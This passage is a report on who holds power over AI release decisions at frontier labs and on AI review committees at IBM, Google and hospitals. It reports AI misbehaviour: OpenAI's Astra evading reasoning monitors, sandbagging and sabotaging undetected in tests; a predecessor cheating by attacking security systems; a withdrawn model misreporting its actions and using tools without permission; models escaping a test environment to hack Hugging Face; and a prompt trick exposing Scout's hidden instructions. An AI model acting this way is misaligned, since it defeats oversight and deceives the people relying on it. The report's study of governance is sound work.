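Three months later OpenAI slowed work on its next flagship model, Astra. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cyber operations. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported that the company would expand its safety testing and pause any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. A White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay the release.

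According to Axios, the Preparedness Framework required the slowdown. If so, the safety staff did not have to persuade the company to slow down, because it had already decided what to do at that level. They still had to judge that the evidence was strong enough to apply the rule. OpenAI did not wait for proof that Astra was dangerous, which made the rule much easier to trigger.

By the start of September, OpenAI was certain that the model could attack hardened software. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes expert-led tests in which the model found unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and a hardened operating system, and turned them into working attacks. The company had used the delay to strengthen its protections, and now believed that they "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm".

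The evidence for that belief was mixed. When testers used known tricks to get forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relied on separate filters and monitoring to catch the roughly one in twelve requests that Astra did not refuse. Testers also gave agents a difficult hacking exercise in which they could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

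OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that businesses would get it first, to give them time to fix their vulnerabilities. OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which came out the same day, disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. One of the company's safeguards is to read the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, and Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without being detected, and it sometimes got away with sabotage. OpenAI also said that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety rules. Six days after the launch, OpenAI updated its *GPT-6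 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report on the model, to caution that finding no failures in a test does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

Somebody therefore had to decide that much better behaviour outweighed somewhat worse visibility. Reasonable people could disagree about that, and a second reviewer is supposed to check this kind of judgement. Both announcements use "we" throughout and name no decision-maker. Under the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group should have made a recommendation and the leadership should have decided. Neither announcement mentions the Safety and Security Committee, so readers can't tell from them whether it asked for the August delay, reviewed the safeguards or requested changes.

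Not For Private Gain also objected to the standard OpenAI applied. The Preparedness Framework does not specify safeguards for models at the Critical level, because OpenAI had intended to add them before any model reached it. It had not done so when it gave Astra that rating. OpenAI had promised on 18 August to update the framework, but the campaign thought it was improvising protections that it should have defined beforehand. The objection has force, because if a company writes the standard while preparing the launch, its reviewers have nothing fixed to hold it to, and the people who want to launch can influence both the model and the standard. But OpenAI could hardly have known in April 2025 exactly which protections a model like Astra would need.

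### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it would not launch GPT-6.1 Astra, an improved model planned for October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. The new model was better than its predecessor at completing difficult tasks without help, but it was less consistently honest about which actions it had taken. It was also more likely to proceed without asking the user's permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

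Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). NPR called the decision a delay, while Zeff called it a cancellation. "Cancellation" seems more accurate, since the company said it would concentrate on making later models safer.

Of all the decisions at OpenAI, this looks most like a responsible AI team stopping a release. The safety staff found the problem, the company gave up a launch that was days or weeks away, and the head of the safety team explained why. But Jain's public explanation does not establish that Jain had the power to decide, and the reports do not identify who made the decision. The researchers may have persuaded Altman, the Safety Advisory Group may have made a formal recommendation, or the Safety and Security Committee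 may have stepped in.

OpenAI also gave up less by this decision than it might have, because GPT-6 Astra had been out for less than four weeks and the company still had a new flagship to sell. It had reasons to look cautious, too. The week before, it had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, and executives from the industry were due to meet President Trump the next day. The case is therefore a poor guide to what OpenAI would do if holding back a model left it with nothing new to offer, though none of this suggests that the concerns were insincere.

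Jain's explanation also does not specify how much dishonesty OpenAI would accept in a released model. If a later version were dishonest less often than GPT-6.1 Astra but more often than GPT-6 Astra, an outsider could not tell from this case whether OpenAI would consider it safe enough to release.

### Can the committee check what it is told?

The members of the Safety and Security Committee are part-time directors. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The nonprofit had made its first full-time hires only that March, mostly to give out grants, and it still had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization".

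One reply is that the committee can draw on the company's own experts, which gives it far more expertise than a few directors could have by themselves. About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, according to Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered Kolter's testimony. The agreements with the attorneys general entitle the nonprofit to free staff and resources from the company, and to access the company's models, research and employees.

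But it does not give the committee an independent view. If the directors see only the results that company staff choose to present, they are much like the nurses who signed for a medicine after hearing the first nurse's answer. Kolter's requests for more data suggest that they do more than sign off, but it is unclear whether they could notice that a test had not been run. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of their test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Staff had noticed related warning signs weeks earlier, but there is no public account of whether anyone told the committee. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee its investigation.

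The two boards also overlap almost completely. In September 2026, Kolter was the only one of the nonprofit's ten directors who did not also sit on the company's board. Not For Private Gain counted six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, including David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July and run companies that are OpenAI customers. Directors who sit on both boards should know more about what the company is planning. But if the committee asked the rest of the nonprofit's board for support against the company, it would be asking the company's own directors. They have a legal duty to consider only the mission on such questions, and the agreements require them to take annual training on their two roles, but neither measure removes a director's interest in keeping a customer or supplier happy.

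The teams that supply the committee with evidence may also not last. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on keeping advanced AI under human control, and at the end of 2024 told Campbell that it would dissolve her AGI Readiness team. She left because she saw no other job there where she could do the same kind of work. Kolter testified that other teams had taken over some of the research.

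A report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which handles the Preparedness Framework, is also disputed. In May 2026 Kolter listed the team among the company's safety groups, and the framework published that month gives the head of preparedness the right to propose changes. If the company did later move the team's members elsewhere, it would matter most whether they still ran the same tests and reported to the Safety Advisory Group. That work can continue after a reorganisation, but there may be nobody left with the time or standing to object.

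OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general set deadlines for steps that would answer some of the criticism. By late October 2026, the nonprofit had to have a second director who did not sit on the company's board, and the company's first annual public report on its mission was due around the same time. OpenAI had met neither requirement when Not For Private Gain published its review in September, and it had not published the promised revision of its Preparedness Framework. The campaign asked OpenAI to use the annual report to disclose when the committee had delayed or halted releases, what staff and money the committee had, and how it had learned of safety incidents. The campaign also asked for the board resolution that defines the committee's powers.

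## Who decides on releases at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta?

Outsiders know about release decisions at OpenAI's main competitors mostly from policies the companies publish. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, lists twelve developers with a frontier safety framework, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta. At all four, specialists prepare the evidence and more senior people decide. The companies differ in how precisely they identify the decision-makers and in what someone who disagrees with a decision can do.

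### Anthropic's two approvers

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. It covers catastrophic risks, chiefly from models that could automate AI research, sabotage the institutions that rely on them, or help people make chemical or biological weapons.

At Anthropic, the central document is a Risk Report, which covers the dangers of the company's models, the safeguards, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Anthropic's experts assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues look for weaknesses in it, and outside experts usually comment too. The report and comments then go to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the Responsible Scaling Policy. They make "the ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and what to develop or deploy.

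The experts therefore advise the two executives who decide. The Responsible Scaling Officer must also approve "relevant" decisions to develop or deploy models. This is at least a sign-off, and it could be a veto over the chief executive if both executives have to agree. But the policy has no rule for what happens when they disagree, and it does not specify who appoints the officer or who can dismiss them. Any veto would be much weaker if the chief executive could replace the officer.

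In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A co-founder can probably refuse the chief executive more safely than an ordinary head of responsible AI. However, a chief science officer also helps produce the models, so the appointment combined work that the three lines model separates.

Anthropic's board of directors and Long-Term Benefit Trust usually hear about the decision afterwards. The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can appoint some of its directors. Both the board and the Trust receive the Risk Report, the executives' decision and the internal feedback. The feedback is useful because it shows directors what Anthropic's staff disagreed with.

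The two executives cannot approve the report on their own if marginal risk analysis, as the policy calls it, plays a "major role" in a decision to go ahead. The board and the Trust must then both approve it themselves. Marginal risk analysis is the argument that a model would add little to a danger that already exists. Anthropic might make this argument if, for example, Larch could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen but two rival models already could.

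As written, this is the strongest check in the policy, since it gives two bodies outside management a veto. But the executives have a lot of influence over whether it applies, because they approve the report that explains their reasons and could present the comparison with rivals as a minor consideration. The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo at OpenAI centered on a similar question of who decides whether a model needs a review.

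The timing could also weaken the check. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, not with each launch, and the report covers models that are already public. When Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than any it has analysed, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks. The policy is unclear on whether the board and the Trust must give their approval before such a launch or can give it with the next full report.

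In April 2026, the Trust also gained the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers, who must not have a financial interest in the company. The reviewers have 30 days to comment publicly, and they may receive the report up to a week after the board does. Anthropic could therefore act on the report before they finish, although it says it is working towards having the full review done before the board and the Trust consider the report.

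Employees have some ways to object. At least 200 of them see the unredacted report, whereas before July every employee with regular clearance did. Anthropic attributed the change to its growth and the sensitivity of some of the information. Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and if the complaint is about the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a director. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

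Anthropic has disclosed some lapses and some restraint. Anthropic (2026) records in the policy's update log that in 2024 it finished one round of tests three days late and left basic techniques out of other tests. In May 2025 it added stronger safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, although it was not certain its models required them. In June 2026 it released a safer version of Mythos, its most capable model for cyber operations. Its head of product management for research told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release. The last two cases show that Anthropic will make sacrifices for safety, but none of these cases is a public example of the Responsible Scaling Officer refusing a release that the chief executive wanted.

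The policy would also do little about the problems with Larch. It sets no threshold for cyber operations, so Larch could write malware without crossing one, and dangerous medical advice in Swahili doesn't count as a catastrophic risk under the policy. Anthropic says its usage policy and its research on social impacts deal with other harms. Staff who work on those harms can't rely on the approval steps described here.

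### Why Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's safety staff could point to a simpler rule. The company had described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. The policy set capability thresholds and matched each with a set of safeguards. It implied that Anthropic would stop if a model crossed a threshold before the safeguards were ready.

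The rule was never quite that strict. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, let the company use interim measures to reduce the risk if it could not put the required safeguards in place immediately. The policy also had an escape clause, which *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces through the different versions. In 2023 the clause applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version onwards, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections.

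Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released on 24 February 2026, removed the language that implied a pause. Anthropic now commits to delaying development and deployment in two situations, both involving models that could replace all of its research staff at a competitive cost or that double the pace of AI progress.

- If there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, Anthropic will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
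- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

Neither commitment applies if Anthropic is level with a careless rival, which is the case that worries it most. An April update clarified that the company can still pause whenever it sees fit, but that gives the safety staff nothing to enforce. Before the revision, a researcher who thought Larch had crossed a threshold could point to a rule, but now the researcher would have to convince two executives that Larch's benefits do not justify its risks.

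Anthropic's main reason for the change is that the danger to the world depends on what every developer does. It argues that if careful companies stop and careless ones continue, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose the chance to do safety research on the best models. When it announced the new version, Anthropic (2026) added that the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such trials finished.

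A single company might also have been unable to implement some of the safeguards. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND described the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Meanwhile, governments had moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped.

Williams and Freund also report the company's argument that companies have a reason not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold if doing so triggers a pause or very expensive safeguards. A strict rule can therefore make companies less honest about the evidence, much as an engineer might avoid a test that could block a launch.

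Events that month fit this account, but they also fit a less flattering one. The old policy had a threshold for models that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but that this was becoming harder to rule out and the judgement was more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage. Two weeks later, the new policy dropped the threshold. Anthropic may have replaced a rule that no longer worked, relaxed one that was about to become burdensome, or both.

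Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance at the research organisation GovAI, initially disliked the revision. They thought dropping the commitment made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public promise would have drawn far more scrutiny than publishing a report that admits to a high risk. Other companies had copied Anthropic's framework and might now copy this change. Some people also felt misled, because Anthropic had let them believe the commitment was firmer than its escape clause made it.

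The two became more positive as they studied the details. In their view, Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind, kept the promise and used the escape clause, or dropped the promise and explained why. They preferred the last, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They also valued the Risk Reports, which cover some models the company uses only internally, and noted that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard. Still, Anthropic largely sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

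The argument about careless rivals is more convincing against a long pause than against a delay of a few weeks to fix a filter or repeat a test. With a delay that short, Anthropic would lose some sales but hardly its place at the frontier. The company could have kept a commitment to short delays while giving up the open-ended one. As another modest measure, Williams and Freund suggest requiring the board's approval before Anthropic deploys any model above a certain level of capability. That would give the directors a regular part in release decisions, whether or not the executives relied on a comparison with rivals.

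### Google DeepMind's unnamed approver

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, has a clear release check but reveals little about who controls it. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April, sets thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research. Staff test a new model against these thresholds before its first external release. If the model reaches one, they add safeguards and assess the remaining risk. For the more serious thresholds, they also write a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards have made the risk acceptable.

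Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the model can go to outside users only after "the appropriate governance function" accepts the residual risk. For models that could automate AI research or undermine human control, the function must also accept the residual risk of high-risk uses inside Google before they begin. The framework does not specify what this function is, who belongs to it, or how many members must agree. Its one-paragraph governance section mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews and "escalation procedures". An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the section thin and criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement.

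Version 2.0 of the framework, from February 2025, was more specific. It gave three examples of bodies that could approve the response to a model nearing a threshold: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. None of these names appears in version 3.1.

Google's *Progress Report* (February 2026) gives some of the missing detail. Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum "approves model releases", while separate reviews cover the products that use the models. The forum is probably the governance function that the framework refers to, though neither document connects the two. Google does not explain whether the forum's safety members have a vote, whether one of them could block a release, or whether a senior executive could overrule the forum. Outsiders therefore cannot tell where the safety staff are on the ladder of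 powers.

The same report describes a more senior body, the AGI Futures Council, made up of Google's senior managers and board members of its parent company, Alphabet. The council advises the board and management, giving them "perspectives and recommendations" on the long-term opportunities and risks of AGI. The description doesn't mention any role for the council in individual releases.

The approvers also have a lot of discretion. They may consider whether other companies' public models are as capable and less well protected, in which case releasing Google's model would add less risk. Using this argument at Anthropic requires the approval of the board and the Trust, while at Google DeepMind it is one of the ordinary considerations. The approvers can also allow a small release to trusted testers without the full assessment. Later versions of a model need a new assessment only if Google DeepMind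 judges that they have changed enough to matter, so a product team that wanted to avoid a review would have an incentive to describe its update as minor.

In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking an international safety pledge by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without key safety information (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’ over delayed Gemini*). The company said it was keeping its commitments. The complaint was about publication, so it does not establish that the internal review was poor. But when a company publishes its evidence late, outsiders cannot check the approval in time for the check to matter.

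By contrast, Google initially limited Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners on 30 September 2026, according to Mills (2026), in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*. Koray Kavukçuoğlu, Google's chief AI architect, wrote that "safely releasing frontier capabilities at this level requires a phased approach" (Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*). By 13 October Google had released the model to developers and businesses worldwide, after what a Reuters report called months of delays, as quoted in Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

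Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is far more extensive than the framework's paragraph on governance. It covers weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, and includes independent tests. Argon is the best public example of Google attaching conditions to a release for safety reasons. It is weaker evidence of the safety staff's power, because a chief AI architect can choose a phased release without being forced to. The earlier delays are even weaker evidence, since a model can be late for many reasons.

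### Microsoft's two routes to approval

Microsoft reviews uses of AI separately from the capabilities of its frontier models, and its responsible AI staff have a different role in each process.

The Office of Responsible AI, which Microsoft set up in 2019, writes the company's internal rules and reviews sensitive uses. Under its Responsible AI Standard, a product team must report a planned use that could affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, such as access to a job or a loan. The team must also report a use that could injure people physically or psychologically, or restrict their human rights. A team at Microsoft that wanted to sell Larch as a medical assistant would have to report that use, and the reviewers could then ask about the Swahili answers. Anthropic's framework would not cover those answers, and Google DeepMind's would leave them to other reviews.

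The reviewers advise the product team and can set requirements for the release. Microsoft also has a Responsible AI Council, led by its president and its chief technology officer, which brings together responsible AI specialists and business leaders. The council is a natural place to settle disputes, but its existence does not show that the specialists could win one or that the council would have to hear every objection.

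Microsoft's 2026 transparency report lists more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses, or about nine a week. Its reviews of generative AI products and features average almost fifty a week. The 2024 report listed nearly 300 submissions to the sensitive-uses programme for 2023, so the programme seems to have grown, although a submission may not be the same as a review.

A high count shows that many products reach the reviewers, but not how long they spend on each one or how often they change or refuse one. Nine a week may be manageable if most cases are simple, but if many are like Larch, the reviewers may have to rely on the product team's own account of its model.

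In at least one clear case, Microsoft has withdrawn a product on responsible AI grounds. In June 2022 it announced that it would retire tools intended to infer people's emotions from their faces, citing the lack of scientific agreement about what emotions are and the risk of discrimination. The tools were already on the market, so the decision did not block a launch. It also followed a change in company-wide rules, which is a less confrontational way to win an argument than vetoing one team's release.

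The first edition of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from February 2025, says that the executives in charge of the company's AI governance programme, "or their delegates", make the final decision on deploying a frontier model. Staff first test the model for dangerous capabilities, apply safeguards and test it again. They then send the executives the results and a recommendation to deploy, which has to argue that the safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium, that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that Microsoft can deploy the model securely.

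This only partly answers the question of who at Microsoft judges whether a risk is sufficiently mitigated, because under the rule a delegate could be an independent safety specialist or a manager who needs the model for a product. The process also begins with a recommendation to deploy, so staff who think the model is too dangerous would show it mainly by declining to write one. The framework provides for internal audit and board oversight, which could catch a badly run process later, but neither is a vote on the release.

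Microsoft also sells other companies' models, including OpenAI's. Its early test of GPT-4 in India illustrates why it needs rules for products built on another company's model as well as for its own models.

### Meta's leadership team and automated reviews

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, first published in February 2025, covers catastrophic outcomes from cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. It classifies models as moderate, high or critical risk. A model is critical risk if it would uniquely enable someone to carry out a catastrophic attack and Meta cannot make it safe enough. Meta will stop developing these models. It will not release a high-risk model, which would make such an attack significantly easier, until safeguards bring the risk down to moderate.

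Research and product teams assess the residual risk, with help from specialists in other fields as needed. A leadership team then asks for more tests, requires more safeguards or approves the release. The framework does not specify who sits on the leadership team or whether it includes safety staff. Safety staff therefore advise, as at the other companies, but it is less clear whom they advise.

Meta's definition of the risk also includes the word "uniquely", so Larch might not count as critical if another public model could help someone attack a power grid just as well. Because the comparison with rivals is part of the definition, Meta's leaders may never have to defend that comparison as a separate argument.

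Meta has since published a Safety & Preparedness Report for its model Muse Spark. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* examines it alongside release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The paper argues that readers should be able to follow a company's reasoning from a test result to a safety claim, then to the safeguards and the residual risk. Where a step is missing, readers get a summary of the company's judgement and can only partly trace how it reached its decision. A safety report can include many test results without identifying who weighed them.

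Meta publicly held back a model before the framework existed. In June 2023 it described Voicebox, which could imitate a person's voice from a two-second sample, but did not release the model or its code because of the potential for misuse. Meta did not say whether safety staff made the decision or persuaded someone else to make it.

Most of Meta's launches are changes to Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, not frontier models. For years, human reviewers assessed whether these changes could compromise privacy, harm young people or help harmful content spread. In May 2025 NPR reported, based on internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. The team itself would confirm that it had met them. People would no longer review projects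 by default, but would still do so if a project involved new risks or the team asked them to.

Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and still relied on human expertise for novel or complex issues. But NPR's documents suggested a wider scope, with Meta considering automation in sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people. The two accounts may be compatible, because even a sensitive area can involve many trivial changes. A former Meta executive told NPR that launching faster with less scrutiny would mean higher risks.

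The case for automation is reasonable. Suppose reviewers receive 100 projects and have time to investigate 20 properly. If software handles the 90 simplest, the reviewers can investigate all of the other ten. Software also applies the same rules the day before a launch as three months earlier, while tired reviewers under pressure may not.

But this only works if the dangerous projects are among the ten. The sorting relies on a questionnaire filled in by the product team, which may leave out a risk it hasn't noticed. A human reviewer might have asked whether anyone had tried Larch in Swahili, but a form would reveal the problem only if somebody had thought to include that question. The benefit also shrinks if the company responds by employing fewer reviewers. In October 2025 The New York Times reported that Meta had cut jobs in its risk review organisation, and Meta attributed the cuts partly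 to automation.

The change affects accuracy and also who has power over launches. Product teams usually had to wait for a reviewer's approval, which gave the reviewer something like a sign-off, but now they can usually proceed once they have confirmed their own compliance. Risk staff still influence the result by writing the rules that the software applies, though they can object to a particular launch only if someone sends it to them.

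### How the companies compare

| Company | Who prepares the evidence | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can delay or override | Public examples of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Internal experts | The same experts, in a Risk Report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | No stated rule if the two disagree; board and Trust must approve if comparison with rivals plays a major role | Stronger weapons safeguards in 2025; safer version of Mythos in 2026 |
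| Google DeepMind | Staff who test models and write safety cases | Not specified | Launch Review forum, whose members and voting rules are not public | Unspecified "escalation procedures" | Gemini 4 Argon went to cybersecurity partners first in 2026 |
| Microsoft | Model and product teams | Staff who assess the model; Office of Responsible AI for sensitive uses | Executives or their delegates, for frontier models | The same executives; the Office can set requirements for sensitive uses | Retirement of emotion-recognition tools, announced in 2022 |
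| Meta | Research and product teams | Those teams, with other specialists as needed | A leadership team, for frontier models; often an automated process for product changes | The leadership team can require more tests or safeguards | Voicebox withheld in 2023 |
| OpenAI | Safety and preparedness teams | Safety Advisory Group | Company leadership | Safety and Security Committee can delay or halt a release | Two formal requests for delay; GPT-6.1 Astra withheld in 2026 |

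## Do responsible AI teams in other companies have real power?

Most companies that use AI buy a frontier model rather than train one, or build a smaller system for a single task, and a committee may review how they plan to use it. A hospital committee might review a tool that predicts which patients will develop sepsis, and a software company's committee might review a client's request for face recognition. Some of these committees can reject a proposal, but their members usually include executives and other specialists as well as responsible AI staff, so that power does not give the responsible AI team its own veto.

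### Committees that turn down business

IBM's AI Ethics Board dates from 2019. It had about 20 members, all department leaders, when Reuters (2021) described its work. The chief privacy officer and the global leader for AI ethics co-chaired it. According to IBM (2024), a committee of the company's most senior leaders oversees the board.

Many cases never reach the board because "focal points", employees trained in AI ethics in each business unit, review projects first and handle the low-risk ones themselves. As Reed explains in *What should an AI ethics governance framework look like?*, a focal point asks who will use the system, whether it could violate anyone's rights, and what the board decided in earlier cases. Higher-risk projects get a formal assessment and go to the board, and some uses always need its approval.

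This lets IBM review far more projects than 20 department leaders could. But a focal point represents the unit whose project is under review. If a sales team at IBM wanted to offer Larch to a clinic, a colleague from the same unit might decide whether the board heard about it.

The board can attach conditions to a project or refuse it. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a client asked IBM to adapt its face-recognition technology to detect fevers and face coverings. The board declined because manual checks would work and intrude less on people's privacy. The refusal supports IBM's claim that the board makes decisions about products and services, whereas Reed describes it as defining and advising on policies.

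IBM's five-year review of the board gives no numbers for cases, approvals or refusals, and mentions no way to appeal. IBM has since renamed the board the Responsible Technology Board. On IBM's current web page, the board's co-chairs compare governance to the brakes on a car, which "give us the ability to drive faster".

In 2020 a committee at Google rejected a deal with a financial firm that wanted AI to help it decide whom to lend to, although Google Cloud thought such systems could bring in billions of dollars a year. The committee, which staff called Lemonaid, was made up of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers, and its vote was unanimous. Its members thought a system trained on past lending could repeat past discrimination. They also ruled out all other deals on creditworthiness until Google could address the problem.

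Lemonaid was reviewing a proposed deal, before Google had built the system or announced a launch date, so Google had less to lose by refusing than Larch's company would. Google Cloud's head of responsible AI and her counterpart in sales had both wanted a general ruling on such deals, so the case does not show what would have happened if the sales staff had fought for this one. The vote was unanimous, so it is also unclear whether the ethics specialists could have stopped the deal by themselves.

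Microsoft's panel on sensitive uses spent more than two years debating software that could copy a person's voice from a short sample. The review ended in approval, and Microsoft fully released the software in February 2021 with restrictions, including a check that the speaker had consented. The review therefore changed the terms of the release, and probably its date, without blocking it.

Reuters learned of these decisions from the companies' own ethics chiefs, who had good reason to choose examples of their committees working well.

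### Two hospital committees

Some hospitals publish more about their procedures. In *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment*, Liao, Adelaine and colleagues (2022) describe the committee that reviews predictive systems affecting clinical care at UW Health, the Wisconsin hospital system where they work. It does not review models that only estimate whether a patient will pay the bill. Its members cover clinical care, data science, IT and ethics, and include a law professor and staff from the diversity office.

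Anyone who wants to use a new tool first answers some basic questions on a form. If the committee thinks the tool is worth pursuing, it sets up a subcommittee of experts to examine the tool and complete the form. The tool can't be approved until they have finished. UW Health's rules require tests on its own patient data, so the reviewers don't have to rely on the seller's results. The subcommittee keeps meeting after the launch to monitor the tool.

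By August 2022 this process had covered nine applications. Liao and colleagues count ten deployments, some of them replacements for earlier versions, along with two retirements and one "non-deployment". UW Health never fully deployed that last tool because it found that the tool performed too poorly to use on patients. The retirements were not safety decisions. For example, one hospital stopped using a model that predicted crowded days in its emergency department after increasing its regular staffing.

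One rejected tool is not much evidence, but it shows that the process could end in rejection. Liao and colleagues also acknowledge that the committee might never learn about AI that a vendor includes in a larger product without advertising it as an algorithm.

Duke Health, a hospital system in North Carolina, requires staff to register every electronic algorithm that may affect patient care, according to Duke AI Health's *New Requirements For Algorithms that Involve Patient Care at Duke*. The Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support (ABCDS) Oversight Committee then evaluates them. Duke AI Health's *The ABCDS Oversight Committee* lists members including doctors, nurses, a biostatistician, a university lawyer and the director of the board that reviews research on human subjects. Duke Health describes checkpoints from a tool's development or purchase through to its use on patients.

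Two committee leaders describe its approach differently. Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos, who directs the oversight programme, says in Duke University's *Duke’s Human Approach to AI in Health Care* that if a tool creates more risk than benefit, or the answers are unclear, "we do not move forward". Eric Poon, the committee's co-chair, told Wicklund (2025), in *How to Balance AI Adoption with Governance*, that "we don't ask for a mountain of evidence up front" and that Duke needs to "fail often and fail fast". Duke was then investing in roughly 80 AI products. The two statements are compatible if Duke lets small trials begin easily and requires more evidence before expanding a tool's use.

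Duke seems to have taken roughly this approach with Scout, a tool that searches a patient's records and summarises them with citations. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Scout cut task time by 37.6% without reducing accuracy in a randomised trial in late 2025. Duke's security office then spent the first months of 2026 trying to misuse it. The testers failed to extract one patient's data from another's record, but they found a trick that revealed more of Scout's hidden instructions than its developers intended. They also found that nobody could independently verify its activity logs. The developers dealt with the findings before the wider rollout.

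The oversight committee gave its confirmation on 27 April, and Duke opened Scout to 8,306 eligible accounts on 9 July. By then, 867 people had already used it, because a limited launch had begun the previous September and access kept expanding to new departments during the review. These early users had some oversight, since they had joined under a research protocol with training and written consent. But the committee's approval controlled only the system-wide launch, and it would have been harder to refuse a tool that hundreds of colleagues were already using than one that was only a proposal.

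The committee also approved a general tool without being able to foresee all its uses. Over 11 months, Scout's users wrote 46,485 different prompts and saved 752 tasks for reuse. Yeh and colleagues recommend oversight in proportion to how widely people use something, which would mean checking a prompt shared across the hospital more carefully than one that a single doctor types once.

Suresh Balu sits on the oversight committee, co-authored the Scout study, and belongs to the institute that built the tool. Someone in this position would normally step aside when the committee discussed the tool, and Balu may have done so. Hospitals with few AI experts will often face this conflict of interest, because the people best able to judge a tool may have helped build it.

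### How many committees can refuse?

Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024) studied how review boards make decisions in *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*. Between July and September 2023 they interviewed 17 people who worked with AI or data science at companies, government agencies, universities and nonprofits. Eight of the 17 had a review board, and five of those boards could decide whether a system went ahead.

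| Sector | What the board reviews | How it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Systems, according to risk | No power to decide |
| Technology | Documentation | No power to decide |
| Health | Every system | Majority vote |
| Health | Documentation | Unanimous vote |
| Health | Every system | The co-chairs decide |
| Health | Whatever developers ask it to review | No power to decide |
| Finance (two boards) | Every system, in more depth if the risk is higher | Consensus |

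One health board requires unanimity, so its ethics specialists have a veto. The two finance boards decide by consensus, which may give their members a similar power.

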